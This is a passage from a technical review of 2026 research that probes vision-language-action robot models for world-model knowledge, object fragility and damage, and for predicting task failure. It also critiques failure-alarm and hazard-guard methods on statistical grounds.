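Each moment in the recordings has only one continuation. If the gripper has just closed around a bowl, the arm will usually lift the bowl and carry it to the plate. A probe that can identify this moment can predict the usual change in the picture, even if OpenVLA doesn't encode the effect of lifting.

Robot models do encode the stage of a task in an easily readable form. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on π0.5's activations to predict the share of an episode remaining. It reached an R-squared of 0.95 at layer 0 of the language model, close to the encoded image. Naming a different object in the instruction hardly changed the probe's output, so it was probably relying on the image alone. Their later paper, *Progress Probes P²*, extends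 the result to tasks on a real robot.

If OpenVLA resembles π0.5 here, the task stage can also be decoded from its input embeddings. Stage could then explain much of the probes' R-squared, but it would less easily explain why probes of the activations do better than probes of the embeddings. A baseline given the task and the time remaining would help settle this. Molinari and colleagues didn't run one. Zhang and colleagues ran baselines built on progress or time remaining on LIBERO-Goal, but to predict whether an attempt would eventually succeed. Those baselines did substantially worse than probes of OpenVLA. So stage isn't always enough to match the probes, though predicting success is a different problem from predicting how the picture changes over 1.5 seconds.

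The upcoming movement is a likelier explanation for the advantage over embeddings, because OpenVLA's layers exist to compute it. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe that did not use the candidate movement predicted the gripper's displacement with an R-squared of 0.83 to 0.91. But that probe used activations from the tokens that the model turns directly into actions, where the movement should be easiest to find, and averaging over tokens may hide it.

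There is also evidence against this explanation. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that linear probes separate action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA, though they read them accurately in π0.5. If so, Molinari and colleagues' linear probes may have had access to only part of the information about the next movement. Even partial information would help them predict changes in the scene, since the arm is often the largest moving object in the image.

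For the same reason, a probe may score high on the scene embedding and still predict little about the objects. Suppose the arm's motion accounts for 90% of the variance in the embedding's change and a mug's motion accounts for 2%. A probe that predicts two thirds of the variance from the arm and none from the mug would score 0.60, about the same as the best probes at 30 steps. A direction in the embedding might separate broken mugs from intact ones, but nothing in LIBERO breaks, so these data can't show whether the probes would predict changes along that direction.

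### Testing the claim with chosen actions

A stronger test would try several actions from the same state, as Jeong and colleagues did with OpenVLA-OFT. Even a probe that ignored the candidate movement predicted most of the variance in how the mugs moved, so a probe can score in the range that Molinari and colleagues report without information about alternative actions.

In the concept paper *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) treat the question as open and propose a related test. They would freeze the vision encoder of OpenVLA or a similar model and train a new network to predict the next embedding from recent embeddings, the robot's pose and an action. The training data would mix demonstrations with random movements, to cover actions that a skilled operator wouldn't take. They would then check whether the predicted embeddings still contain objects' outlines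 and depth. They plan to train the network next.

Mastouri Kashani and colleagues argue that success would suggest that VLA models contain a usable model of the world's dynamics. That seems too strong, because the new network would learn the dynamics itself. Success would show that the embeddings retain enough detail for prediction. A world model built on them would need that detail, but its presence doesn't show that OpenVLA has a world model. Failure would be more informative about OpenVLA, if the new network had enough data and could predict well from another encoder's embeddings.

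### The proposal to veto bad plans

Molinari and colleagues suggest using their probes to check a robot's plan before it moves. A probe of a middle layer would predict the change in the scene embedding. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few ideally interpretable features, would translate this prediction into terms a person can understand. The system would then locate each feature in the image. If the robot is about to pick up a mug, for instance, the "mug" feature should weaken in the patch showing the table and strengthen in the patch showing the arm. A person or program would compare the predicted changes with the intended action and approve or veto the plan. Molinari and colleagues mention surgical assistance as a possible use.

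The researchers didn't build the system, and they name two obstacles. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, and they didn't train one. They also averaged over patches, so their probes can't show where in the image a change will happen. They prove that the change in the average equals the average of the patches' changes, but one can't work out each patch's change from that average. New probes would have to predict each patch separately.

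They hope to build on existing sparse autoencoders for CLIP, an image encoder that they say OpenVLA uses. But OpenVLA's encoder combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, so an autoencoder trained on CLIP's embeddings would need retraining.

A veto only requires predicting what will happen if the robot goes ahead, which is close to what these probes do. It doesn't necessarily require predictions for actions the robot wouldn't take. But a veto matters most when something unusual is about to happen, and a probe fitted mostly to routine episodes will tend to predict the routine change, such as a mug arriving safely on its plate, even when the grip is about to slip. To find out whether the system would work, researchers would need to score the probe on the moments just before episodes go wrong.

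## What is known about breakage, fragility and damage

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe that predicts from a VLA model's activations whether an object will break when the robot drops it. The closest evidence comes from probes for how fragile an object is and from experiments on how roughly robot models handle objects.

A few other probes come close to testing for damage. Jeong and colleagues predicted how a candidate movement would shift two mugs, but the mugs were rigid and couldn't break. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small recurrent network on the activations of π0.5 and of GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from the chipmaker Nvidia. The network predicts a coming failure and assigns it one of ten failure modes, which include failed grasps, failed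 placements and a lack of progress. Those three describe how the task went wrong, so losing grip of an egg and losing grip of a rubber ball could get the same label.

### What a breakage probe would need

A lack of labels is probably one reason for the gap, since nothing breaks in most robot simulators. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, describe a plug-in for two other simulators that gives every object a health value, starting at 100. For each part of an object, the plug-in adds up the contact forces along the direction in which the part is accelerating (F∥) and those at right angles to it (F⊥). A hard landing mainly produces the former and a squeeze mainly the latter. At each step of the simulation the part loses

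Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − F₀, 0)

points of health, where F₀ is the load it can take without harm, Λ sets how fast damage builds up, and α and β set its sensitivity to impacts and squeezes. Suppose α and β are 1, F₀ is 50 newtons and Λ is 0.5 points per newton. An impact of 130 newtons that lasts one step then costs 40 points, while one of 40 newtons costs nothing.

A researcher could label a drop as a breakage if health falls below a cut-off. The labels would be rough, because users set the constants by hand for each object, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the computed damage may differ from real damage. If someone gave a steel cup a low F₀, a probe could fail even on a network that accurately encodes the difference between steel and porcelain.

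The drops themselves are easier to produce. FailBench, a simulation framework from *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026), can make a gripper fail at any chosen moment and records the contact forces that follow. Choosing the moment matters because in ordinary recordings an object's state changes together with the arm's pose, the progress of the task and what the camera can see. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) warns that a probe can therefore predict the state accurately from context and still respond weakly when the state alone changes. A breakage probe could, for example, read how far the task has progressed instead of height.

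### Probing for fragility

Xu comes closest to studying breakage, by probing seven VLA models for object fragility, but fragility is a property of the object and not an outcome of an action.

The study covers 200 objects from OXE and 88 from DROID, two large collections of real robot recordings. To get the fragility labels from GPT-4.1, Xu asked about every pair of objects within a collection in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever object came first, and then turned the answers into a score for each object with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. It chooses scores s so that the probability of object i winning against object j is

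1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)).

If a wine glass scores 2 and a mug scores 1, the glass should win about 73% of comparisons between them.

The probe also compares pairs of objects. It computes w · (x_i − x_j) + b from their pooled activations, x_i and x_j, and predicts that object i is more fragile if the result is positive. The activations come from a frame 30% of the way through an episode, with the instruction "pick up the" followed by the object's name. Xu held out a fifth of the objects for the test pairs. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right.

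The table gives the scores for the tokens that name the object, averaged over the seven models and both collections, and shows how well GPT-4.1's labels agreed with reference data for each property.

| Property | Accuracy above chance | Agreement of the labels with reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as food or tool | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Material | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Makes a characteristic sound | 0.31 | 0.96 |
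| Price | 0.30 | not validated |
| Fragility | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Mass | 0.19 | about 0.84 |

A score of 0.19 above chance means the probes ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. The fairest comparison is with sound and price, which use the same pairwise test and for which the probes ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. Fragility therefore seems harder to decode than some properties that matter less for handling an object.

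Part of this gap could come from the labels. GPT-4.1 disagreed with human judgments on about a fifth of fragility comparisons, but on only 4% of sound comparisons. Xu considers the labels good enough, because a label needed 70% agreement among annotators to be accepted in the human reference data for fragility. That standard is reasonable for a study of averages, but where people disagree about which of two objects is more fragile, GPT-4.1's answer may be partly arbitrary and therefore hard for any probe to predict. The 780 test pairs from OXE also involve only 40 objects, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs.

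It's also unclear how much the result has to do with robots. The labels depend only on an object's name, and the probe works best on the activations for that name. It could therefore do well on a model that had only learned how people write about wine glasses and hammers. Running the same probe on ordinary word vectors, which use no images or robot data, would show how much of the 0.19 comes from vocabulary alone.

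### Fragility in the distances between objects

Xu's second measure, representational similarity analysis, involves no fitting. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the cosine distance of their activations and how much their fragility scores differ. It is high if objects of similar fragility have similar activations, and near zero if fragility is unrelated to the distances.

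Probes could decode fragility from all the camera and action tokens, but its correlation was zero or below for each of them. For the camera tokens, price had the strongest correlation, at 0.28 for the third-person camera and 0.31 for the wrist camera. For the name tokens, location (the room where the object is usually found) and material had the strongest correlations, at 0.29 and 0.28, and no physical property exceeded 0.21. Xu reports the highest value across all layers, which makes the lack of a positive correlation for fragility more convincing.

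The two results are compatible. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one that encodes colour and varies by 100 between objects, and one that encodes fragility and varies by 1. A probe can read fragility perfectly by ignoring the first number, while the distances between objects depend almost entirely on colour. The low correlation therefore shows that fragility isn't one of the main ways these activations differ between objects. The network could still use fragility, since its later layers can pick out a single direction, as a probe does.

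### What robot training did to fragility

Each VLA model started as a vision-language model, so Xu ran the same probes on the original versions. In the name tokens, robot training lowered the score for 11 of the 12 properties. The score fell by 0.10 for fragility, 0.08 for mass and 0.07 for deformability, three of the four largest drops. Judging by these figures, probes of the original models put roughly 79% of pairs in the correct order of fragility. SmolVLA's training left its vision-language layers unchanged, so the loss presumably comes from the other six models.

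In the camera tokens, by contrast, the probe's score rose by 0.03 for fragility and 0.08 for mass. The model may have moved a little of this information from words to images, but the gain for fragility is much smaller than the drop in the word tokens. A simpler explanation is that robot training rewards the network for locating and reaching the object named in the instruction, and general knowledge about that object fades because nothing in the training objective preserves it.

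### When the object gets heavier

In 23 LIBERO tasks, Xu also tested whether six of the robot models adjust to an object's mass. People lift heavy things later and more slowly than light ones, so Xu examined the first ten movement commands from the moment the gripper starts to close on the object. For the models that plan 50 steps at a time, Xu kept only episodes in which all ten commands belonged to a plan made before the lift. The test therefore measures whether the model anticipates the weight rather than reacts to it.

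In 13 tasks the container was opaque, so a model could learn that it was full only from the instruction. Rewording the instruction affected success more than the mass did. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% with a full container, but it fell nearly as far when Xu only reworded the container's name. For each of the six models, the success rate was at most 8 percentage points lower with a full container than with an "empty" one. SmolVLA did lift more slowly, but it did so with every new wording.

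| Change to the object's name | Mass | Change in SmolVLA's commanded lift per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, such as "carton of milk" | Unchanged | −6.9 mm |
| Reworded with "empty" | Unchanged | −9.3 mm |
| Reworded with "full" | Contents added | −9.2 mm |

For the other five models, changing the wording altered the commands no more than rerunning the same task did.

In the other 10 tasks, Xu drew coffee or soup inside open mugs and bowls and made them 8 to 25 times heavier. Success fell for every model, for example from 90% to 77% for π0.5. Only π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lift noticeably, and both lifted the heavier object faster. These tasks did not include full-looking mugs and bowls at their original mass, so the unfamiliar appearance may have caused some of the failures. Mass in LIBERO's training episodes also depends only on an object's size, so training on them would not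 have taught the models to treat a full mug differently.

### Grips that would crush an egg

Robot models also grip fragile objects too hard. *ManiPhysicsBench* records where the gripper's two jaws touch an object, in what direction they press and how hard. After the attempt, a physics solver increases the load on a detailed model of the object in the same grip until the object would crack or deform permanently. That load is the grip's damage threshold. For eggs, the solver's shell model came within 8% to 21% of breaking loads measured in laboratory tests.

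The table gives averages for ten public robot models on SimplerEnv, a simulated test bed.

| Object | Completed the task | Completed it without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Walnut | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The force depends on the robot's controller as well as the model. The model commands a target opening, and if an object is in the way, the controller presses harder the further the target lies beyond the object's surface. A command to close fully therefore produces a strong grip. Most of the models' commands were close to fully open or fully closed, with a similar distribution for eggs, cherry tomatoes and walnuts. When a model did not damage an object, where it gripped may have helped. π0 left the small plastic portion cup intact in 86% of its successful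 attempts on LIBERO and in none of those on SimplerEnv, and the cup's damage threshold depends strongly on where it is gripped.

The all-or-nothing commands may come from the training data. Standard training pipelines often reduce the gripper's position to two labels, open and closed, so no demonstration shows the model a half-closed grip. To test this, the researchers retrained one model, QwenGR00T, with graded labels that called for a gentler grip on delicate objects. Among its successful attempts on the more delicate objects, the share without damage rose from 20% to 64%. The model still closed almost fully on a slippery ice cube, so it had not simply learned to grip everything more gently. But its success rate fell from 71% to 39%, and it never moved an egg or a paper cup without damage. The original version had also trained on more data and with different settings, so the labels may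 not explain the whole change.

*ManiPhysicsBench* covers only gripping. Balaji and colleagues include drops, impacts and damage to the robot itself in their tests of GR00T, which received no extra training. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%, and it turned on a stove in 88% but safely in only 8%.

### Physics that the camera can't see

Some of the relevant physical properties aren't in the model's input. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) had robots throw objects into containers beyond the arm's reach. For a test on a real robot, they printed three cubes that look the same: a standard one, one with a metal insert near a corner, and a light, hollow one that they paired with slippery tape on the gripper. GR00T N1.7, which relies on cameras, succeeded on 16%, 12% and 4% of throws respectively. ForceVLA, which also reads a force sensor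 in the wrist, succeeded on 58%, 56% and 40%.

As with Xu's milk carton, a camera-only model can't distinguish the cubes before lifting them, so its failures here aren't evidence that it lacks an understanding of mass. Vo and colleagues plausibly attribute ForceVLA's lead to the sensor, but the lead was about as large on the standard cube as on the other two, so other differences between the models may also matter.

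In simulation, giving the models the true mass, centre of mass and friction roughly doubled their success, although one of the three models, DynamicVLA, didn't improve. Success rates in the full benchmark were below 3%, and about 89% of failures happened before the throw began, mostly because the robot never held the object properly. When the robot did throw, only about 6% of throws succeeded. A low overall score on a physics benchmark can therefore reflect problems with grasping more than problems with physics.

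### Asking models what will happen

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) asked models explicitly about consequences. It used pairs of scenes in which the same action is harmless in one and hazardous in the other, such as pulling out a book with or without something heavy on top. Given a picture and a proposed action, models were close to chance at judging whether the action was hazardous. Ten volunteers who judged 30 of the scenes averaged 95.7%. The models did much better at questions about the layout, such as whether one object is supporting another. So they could often identify the relation that creates the hazard without working out what would follow from it.

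Liu and colleagues used these questions to test language-model planners and world models, which predict future states. For VLA models, they measured only behaviour and didn't probe activations. OpenVLA, for instance, triggered the hazard in 80% of hazardous scenes. The researchers acknowledge that such behaviour can't show whether the model failed at predicting the outcome, perceiving the scene or carrying out the movement.

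One of their comparisons suggests that general vision-language models contain more of this knowledge than the near-chance scores imply. They prompted Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no training on the hazards, to reason about safety and used it as a guard that could block a robot's actions. Without the guard, OpenVLA and π0 triggered the hazard in about 86% of hazardous scenes and completed about 89% of safe ones. With it, these figures fell to 20% and 67%. The guard removed about three quarters of the hazards but only a quarter of the successes, whereas blocking actions at random would have reduced both by the same proportion. Training the guard on examples reduced the hazard rate further, to 7%, and caused fewer safe attempts to fail.

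### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A robot may crush an egg because its model has no information that eggs are fragile, or because the model has that information but doesn't use it. The gripping results fit both explanations. For example, a model that had learned only the gripper commands "open" and "closed" would crush eggs even if its activations encoded their exact breaking strength.

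People show the same pattern. Balaji and colleagues had human operators steer simulated robots through tasks such as picking up an egg, with and without a display of each object's health. The display made their demonstrations significantly safer in several tasks. The operators surely knew that eggs break, but without the display they couldn't tell how hard the gripper was squeezing. Policies trained on the less careful demonstrations did more damage. A robot can therefore learn careless handling from a demonstrator who knows the object is fragile.

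Xu's results are some evidence that the models partly encode fragility, since it was decodable above chance in models from several of the families that *ManiPhysicsBench* tested. But ordering 69% of pairs correctly requires much less precise information than predicting how hard one can squeeze a particular egg. Xu suspects that the training signal is responsible, because demonstrations mainly record whether the task succeeded, so a single way of moving may be good enough for many objects. This would explain both why the models learn little about fragility and why they don't act on what they do learn.

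For gripping, the two-valued labels seem the best-supported explanation, because changing them changed the behaviour. They can't be the only cause, since the retrained model still crushed paper cups. For drops, there is hardly any evidence for any explanation. A robot that lets go of a mug too high above the table might have misjudged the height, lost its grip, or made no prediction of what the fall would do.

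Probing a model while it makes the mistake would help separate these explanations. A researcher could record the activations from the steps at which the gripper closes on eggs, walnuts and other objects, train a probe to predict each object's damage threshold, and test it on objects excluded from training. If the probe succeeded on a model that crushes the eggs anyway, the information would be present in the activations, and the fault would lie between them and the gripper command. If it failed while a probe for the object's size succeeded, missing knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

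## Whether probes can predict task success and failure

A VLA model's activations help predict whether an attempt will succeed, but much of the same information is available in the camera image. Researchers have studied success more than breakage, probably because standard simulators already label success. High scores are easy to misread because a probe may be detecting how much time has passed, which task the robot is doing, or a mistake that anyone watching could see. The studies differ in how well they rule out these explanations.

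### Predicting the ending from one frame

Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo targets, which are based on how each attempt ended. Every frame of a failed attempt gets a target of 0. The last frame of a successful attempt gets 1, and the target shrinks by 1% with each step back. Reinforcement learning often builds targets from a network's own estimates for later states instead, which can be unstable. Monte Carlo targets are noisy, however. If a bowl misses the plate by a millimetre, every frame of that attempt gets a 0, the same as in an attempt where the robot never moved.

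The table gives held-out R-squared on LIBERO-Goal, using the best layer of each model.

| Probe reads | Split by episode | Split by task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot pose | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the attempt elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DINOv2 and CLIP, which never trained on robot actions, score within 0.09 of the VLA models. Even a random projection, which compresses its input with untrained random weights, reaches most of the VLA models' score. Most of the information the probe needs is visible in the image, and a good image encoder makes it easy to read. So the scores don't show that VLA models learned about success from their robot data.

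π0.5's best scores also came from its vision encoder, which processes the image before the instruction comes in. All LIBERO-Goal tasks use the same scene, so this encoder can't tell what the robot is supposed to do except by what the arm is doing. A probe that predicts success without knowing the goal is probably picking up something generic, such as whether the arm is carrying an object or hovering uselessly next to one.

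Later layers do receive the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues tested its effect by changing it while keeping the same image. The probe's output changed, but it scored the original instruction higher than the substitute in only 54% of pairs, whereas a good predictor of success would usually favor the original. The figure was 91% for putting a wine bottle on a rack and 9% for opening the top drawer.

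### Comparing frames from the same task and moment

To control for task and time, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames that came from the same task and time step but had targets at least 0.2 apart. The probe is right about a pair if it gives the higher output to the frame with the higher target. On 4,605 pairs, their main π0.5 probe was right 94% of the time, and the average over ten runs with two layers and several random seeds was 92%. Elapsed time and task identity can't explain this accuracy, because both are the same within each pair.

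The paper compares this with a shuffled control, which scores 50%. That control is uninformative because it randomly swaps which frame in each pair counts as the better one, so any probe would score about 50%. The meaningful comparison would have been with DINOv2 on the same pairs, but the paper reports matched results only for π0.5.

The attempts in a pair can also differ visibly. Suppose two attempts at a task both succeed, one after 100 steps and the other after 160. At step 60 their targets are 0.68 and 0.37, so they form a valid pair, and the probe can order them by detecting which arm is further along. A failure may also already be visible at step 60, with the bowl on its side. Zhang and colleagues didn't mark when each failure began, so the 92% includes both predictions of future mistakes and recognition of past ones.

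### Using the probe to choose actions

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to help π0.5 choose its movements. At each decision, π0.5 sampled 16 candidate action sequences. The researchers ran the first five actions of each in the simulator, recorded the result, and restored the starting state. If any candidates completed the task, the researchers selected the one with the highest probe output from that group. Otherwise, they put the probe output and the simulator's reward on the same scale, added them, and selected the candidate with the highest total.

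| Task | π0.5's usual output | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine bottle on rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, choosing a candidate at random raised success from 26.7% to 33.7%, and selection raised it further to 44.3%. Selection itself therefore added 10.7 percentage points over random choice, a gain that is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.003). On the drawer task, selection brought no real gain. An early run of 50 attempts had suggested a gain of 16 points, but the larger run of 150 did not confirm it.

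It's unclear how much of the gain is due to the probe. The selector also used the simulator's own success signal and reward, and no version of the experiment used those two without the probe. If the simulator gives a reward only for success, then the probe's output alone determined the choice whenever no candidate succeeded, which would be most of the time. Replacing the probe's output with random numbers would show how much the probe contributed.

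In this set-up, the simulator carries out the action and the probe scores the resulting image, so the probe also doesn't predict what an action will do. This is useful for ranking states, but it needs a simulator that can be rewound, and it took about 480 seconds per attempt instead of 22. Zhang and colleagues trained a faster scorer to imitate the selector. Compared with random choice, it raised success from 70% to 86% on the top drawer and lowered it from 50% to 46% on the middle one, with 50 attempts each.

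### How the length of an attempt gives away its ending

LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for detecting failures in OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model that plans several steps at a time. The model typically planned 13 times in successful attempts and 28 times in failed ones. The number of plans alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

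This can inflate the score of any detector that takes its highest output over a whole attempt, because a longer attempt has more chances to produce a high value. Four detectors that Li and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.84 to 1.00 when scored this way. On the first five plans of each attempt, the same detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, and none was distinguishable from chance. That test included only 14 failures, too few to detect a weak signal.

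*SAFE* (2025), an influential failure detector that uses a VLA model's activations, takes its highest output during an attempt as the score. One of its two versions also adds up its outputs during the attempt, so its score can only rise. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks, averaged over four simulated set-ups. Li and colleagues didn't check whether published detectors have the length problem, so it would be wrong to dismiss these results, but they need to be compared with a baseline that uses only each attempt's length.

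Li and colleagues borrow a better method from survival analysis. They pick a time step and compare only the attempts still running, which have all lasted equally long. The comparison is harder to interpret at late time steps, because the successes still running by then are unusually slow.

### Probes for task progress

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their probe's target, the share of an attempt remaining, mixes elapsed time with task progress. But π0.5 doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input, so a probe has to infer it from what the scene looks like. When the researchers blurred the images partway through an attempt, the predicted progress stalled even though time kept passing, so the probe seems to track the visible stage of the task.

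The probe was trained on some tasks and tested on others to check whether it depended on knowing the task. The average R-squared was about 0.05 with one training task and about 0.37 with three, and adding more tasks didn't raise it much further. The best combinations of tasks reached 0.85, but some had negative scores even with many training tasks, so the result depends heavily on which tasks the probe has seen.

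The probe's progress estimates did not depend on the instruction, and π0.5's actions mostly didn't either. When the researchers asked for a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten attempts. A monitor based on this probe would show normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit. Retraining the probe on swapped instructions made its estimates depend on which fruit was named, but its R-squared fell from 0.95 to 0.33. Part of that drop came from using a deeper layer and rough labels that counted every swapped instruction as no progress.

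The October paper, *Progress Probes P²*, tests whether robot training makes progress easier to decode. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5 and to PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from. On successful attempts in simulation, the mean R-squared was 0.83 for π0.5 and 0.69 for PaliGemma. They attribute the difference to training on robot actions. π0.5 had also trained on this simulator's scenes, which might have given it an advantage, but in the earlier paper a version not trained on those scenes did about as well. Robot training does seem to help, although PaliGemma, which had never controlled a robot, already reached most of π0.5's R-squared.

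PaliGemma is a much better baseline than the August paper's, which was a linear probe fitted to the raw observations from 50 episodes. That probe had an R-squared of −2,628 on episodes outside the training distribution. The observations may still contain information about progress despite this score, because a linear formula is a poor way to read pixels.

To turn the probe into a failure alarm, Bhardwaj and colleagues subtract the share of time that should remain:

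alarm score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. The score is high when the robot is behind schedule. Only successful attempts are necessary for training, which is a real advantage, since failures are expensive to collect on real robots.

However, the score rises with time even if the probe is useless. If μ is 100 steps and the probe always outputs 0.5, the alarm score is 0.3 at step 80 and 1.5 at step 200. Such a probe would flag every attempt that runs long, and these are mostly failures. Neither paper compares its alarm with this constant probe. Elapsed time could therefore account for much of the AUROC of 0.91 for whole attempts in simulation, but not all of it, because the same formula scored only 0.61 with activations from Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge robot videos.

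The alarm is also fairly slow. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 19% of failures by halfway through the attempt and 64% by the end.

On a real robot, the researchers marked by hand when each failure began and scored single frames.

| Real-robot task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Move an open bag of candy without spilling | 0.92 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.87 |
| Pick up one spoon without pushing another off the plate | 0.81 |
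| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 |
| Move an open bag of coffee without spilling | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans without spilling | 0.26 |

The pouring task is the closest to a physical accident like breakage, and the probe did worse than chance on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills can happen at random during normal movements and take up little of the image. A spill needn't slow the arm down, so a monitor that looks for delays may miss it. But with only 20 attempts per task, these figures are unreliable. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 on pouring.

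### Why a probe can rank well and warn badly

Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to predict when a failure is about to happen in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut success from 57% to 17%. They then used a logistic probe to identify the last 15 steps before each failure. Among steps from failed attempts, its AUROC was 0.972. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions changed when the image shook slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

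A probe with an AUROC of 0.972 can still give many false warnings, because the steps just before a failure are rare. In a failed attempt of 500 steps, only 16 are in the window, counting the failure itself. A threshold that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give about 14 correct flags and 24 false ones. In a successful attempt, every flag is false. The probe's average precision was 0.352, compared with about 0.03 for guessing if attempts are 500 steps long.

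With unaltered images, the probe started 3.32 warnings per attempt. That count partly reflects the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 5% of the steps in these same runs would exceed it. Even a perfect probe would have exceeded it that often. Some warnings may also have been correct, since OpenVLA often fails even with unaltered images. A higher threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures. To measure that trade-off, researchers would need to set the threshold on one group of attempts and count the false alarms on another.

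A more basic problem with the 0.972 is that the attempts used for fitting and for scoring shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so a test attempt could be nearly a replay of a training attempt. The probe could then score well by memorising when the training attempt failed. The paper's own results hint at this, because the AUROC fell to 0.815 when warnings made the robot pause and the attempts no longer followed their original course. Pausing also puts the robot in unfamiliar situations, though, which could also explain the drop. Mahato and Ren say their results show that the steps can be separated in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new attempts.

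Without refitting, the probe had an AUROC of 0.689 on attempts in which the image shifted around, so it wasn't only detecting the black rectangle. These attempts again used the same tasks and starting positions. A third disturbance, a change of colours, produced no failures in 100 attempts. That is strange, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, and the logging may not have worked properly.

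Comparing steps only within failed attempts prevents the probe from scoring well just by telling hard tasks from easy ones, but it could still do so by tracking elapsed time. If the software detected no specific mistake, it recorded the failure at the time limit, so the steps the probe had to find were the last ones in the attempt. The probe could also rely on mistakes already visible in the images. The software recorded "stalled progress" once the gripper had made almost no headway for 25 steps, so for these failures the whole 15-step window lies inside a stall that has already begun. Mahato and Ren didn't test a baseline that uses only elapsed time or one that uses only images, though they call the image-only baseline a necessary next step.

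### Warnings while the robot can still recover

Activations do change once a failure has begun, but a useful warning has to come earlier. *FailPatch* (2026) fitted a linear probe to distinguish moments before a failure began from later moments in the same attempts, and tested it on whole attempts held out from training. The probe's AUROC was 0.83 with the activations used to generate movements, 0.79 with visual features and 0.69 with the predicted movements. Elapsed time may have raised these scores too, since the moments after a failure begins always come later in the attempt.

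Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated when a failing attempt reaches the point of no return, after which retries almost never succeed. They recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten LIBERO tasks and restored the simulator to moments along each failed attempt in the test set. From each moment, they let OpenVLA try again four times, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return depends on OpenVLA's abilities, so a more skilled robot might still recover after it.

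Rogers and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each time step, using activations averaged over the previous 40 steps. Over all test frames, the AUROC was 0.80 with OpenVLA's raw activations and 0.81 with sparse autoencoder features. Nearly all attempts still running at late time steps end in failure, so the researchers compared the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome at each step. The probes beat this baseline early and in the middle of attempts, which shows that they use more than elapsed time.

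Task identity is a bigger concern, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another. Rogers and colleagues didn't run a baseline for this, but one can be calculated from their success rates. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The probes scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps. Before the point of no return, the autoencoder version scored 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.79, and the raw activations scored 0.65. So the early predictions may come entirely from recognising hard tasks. Comparing attempts within each task would show whether the probes can predict failure beyond that.

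The later predictions seem to reflect visible trouble. Of the 30 attempts in which one autoencoder feature was most active, 29 failed. In the recordings, the robot was standing nearly still next to the object it was supposed to pick up.

As an alarm, the predictor forces a hard choice.

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
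|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Seventy steps is 3.5 seconds in LIBERO, which could be enough time for a person or another program to step in. But at that threshold, the alarm goes off too late or not at all for two thirds of failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues used the timing of each mistake in both training and scoring. A language model marked when the mistake became apparent in each video. They trained their recurrent network only on the part of each failed attempt before that moment, so it couldn't learn what an attempt looks like after it has gone wrong. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes no later than that moment. Their score averages the share of failures caught in time over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20%.

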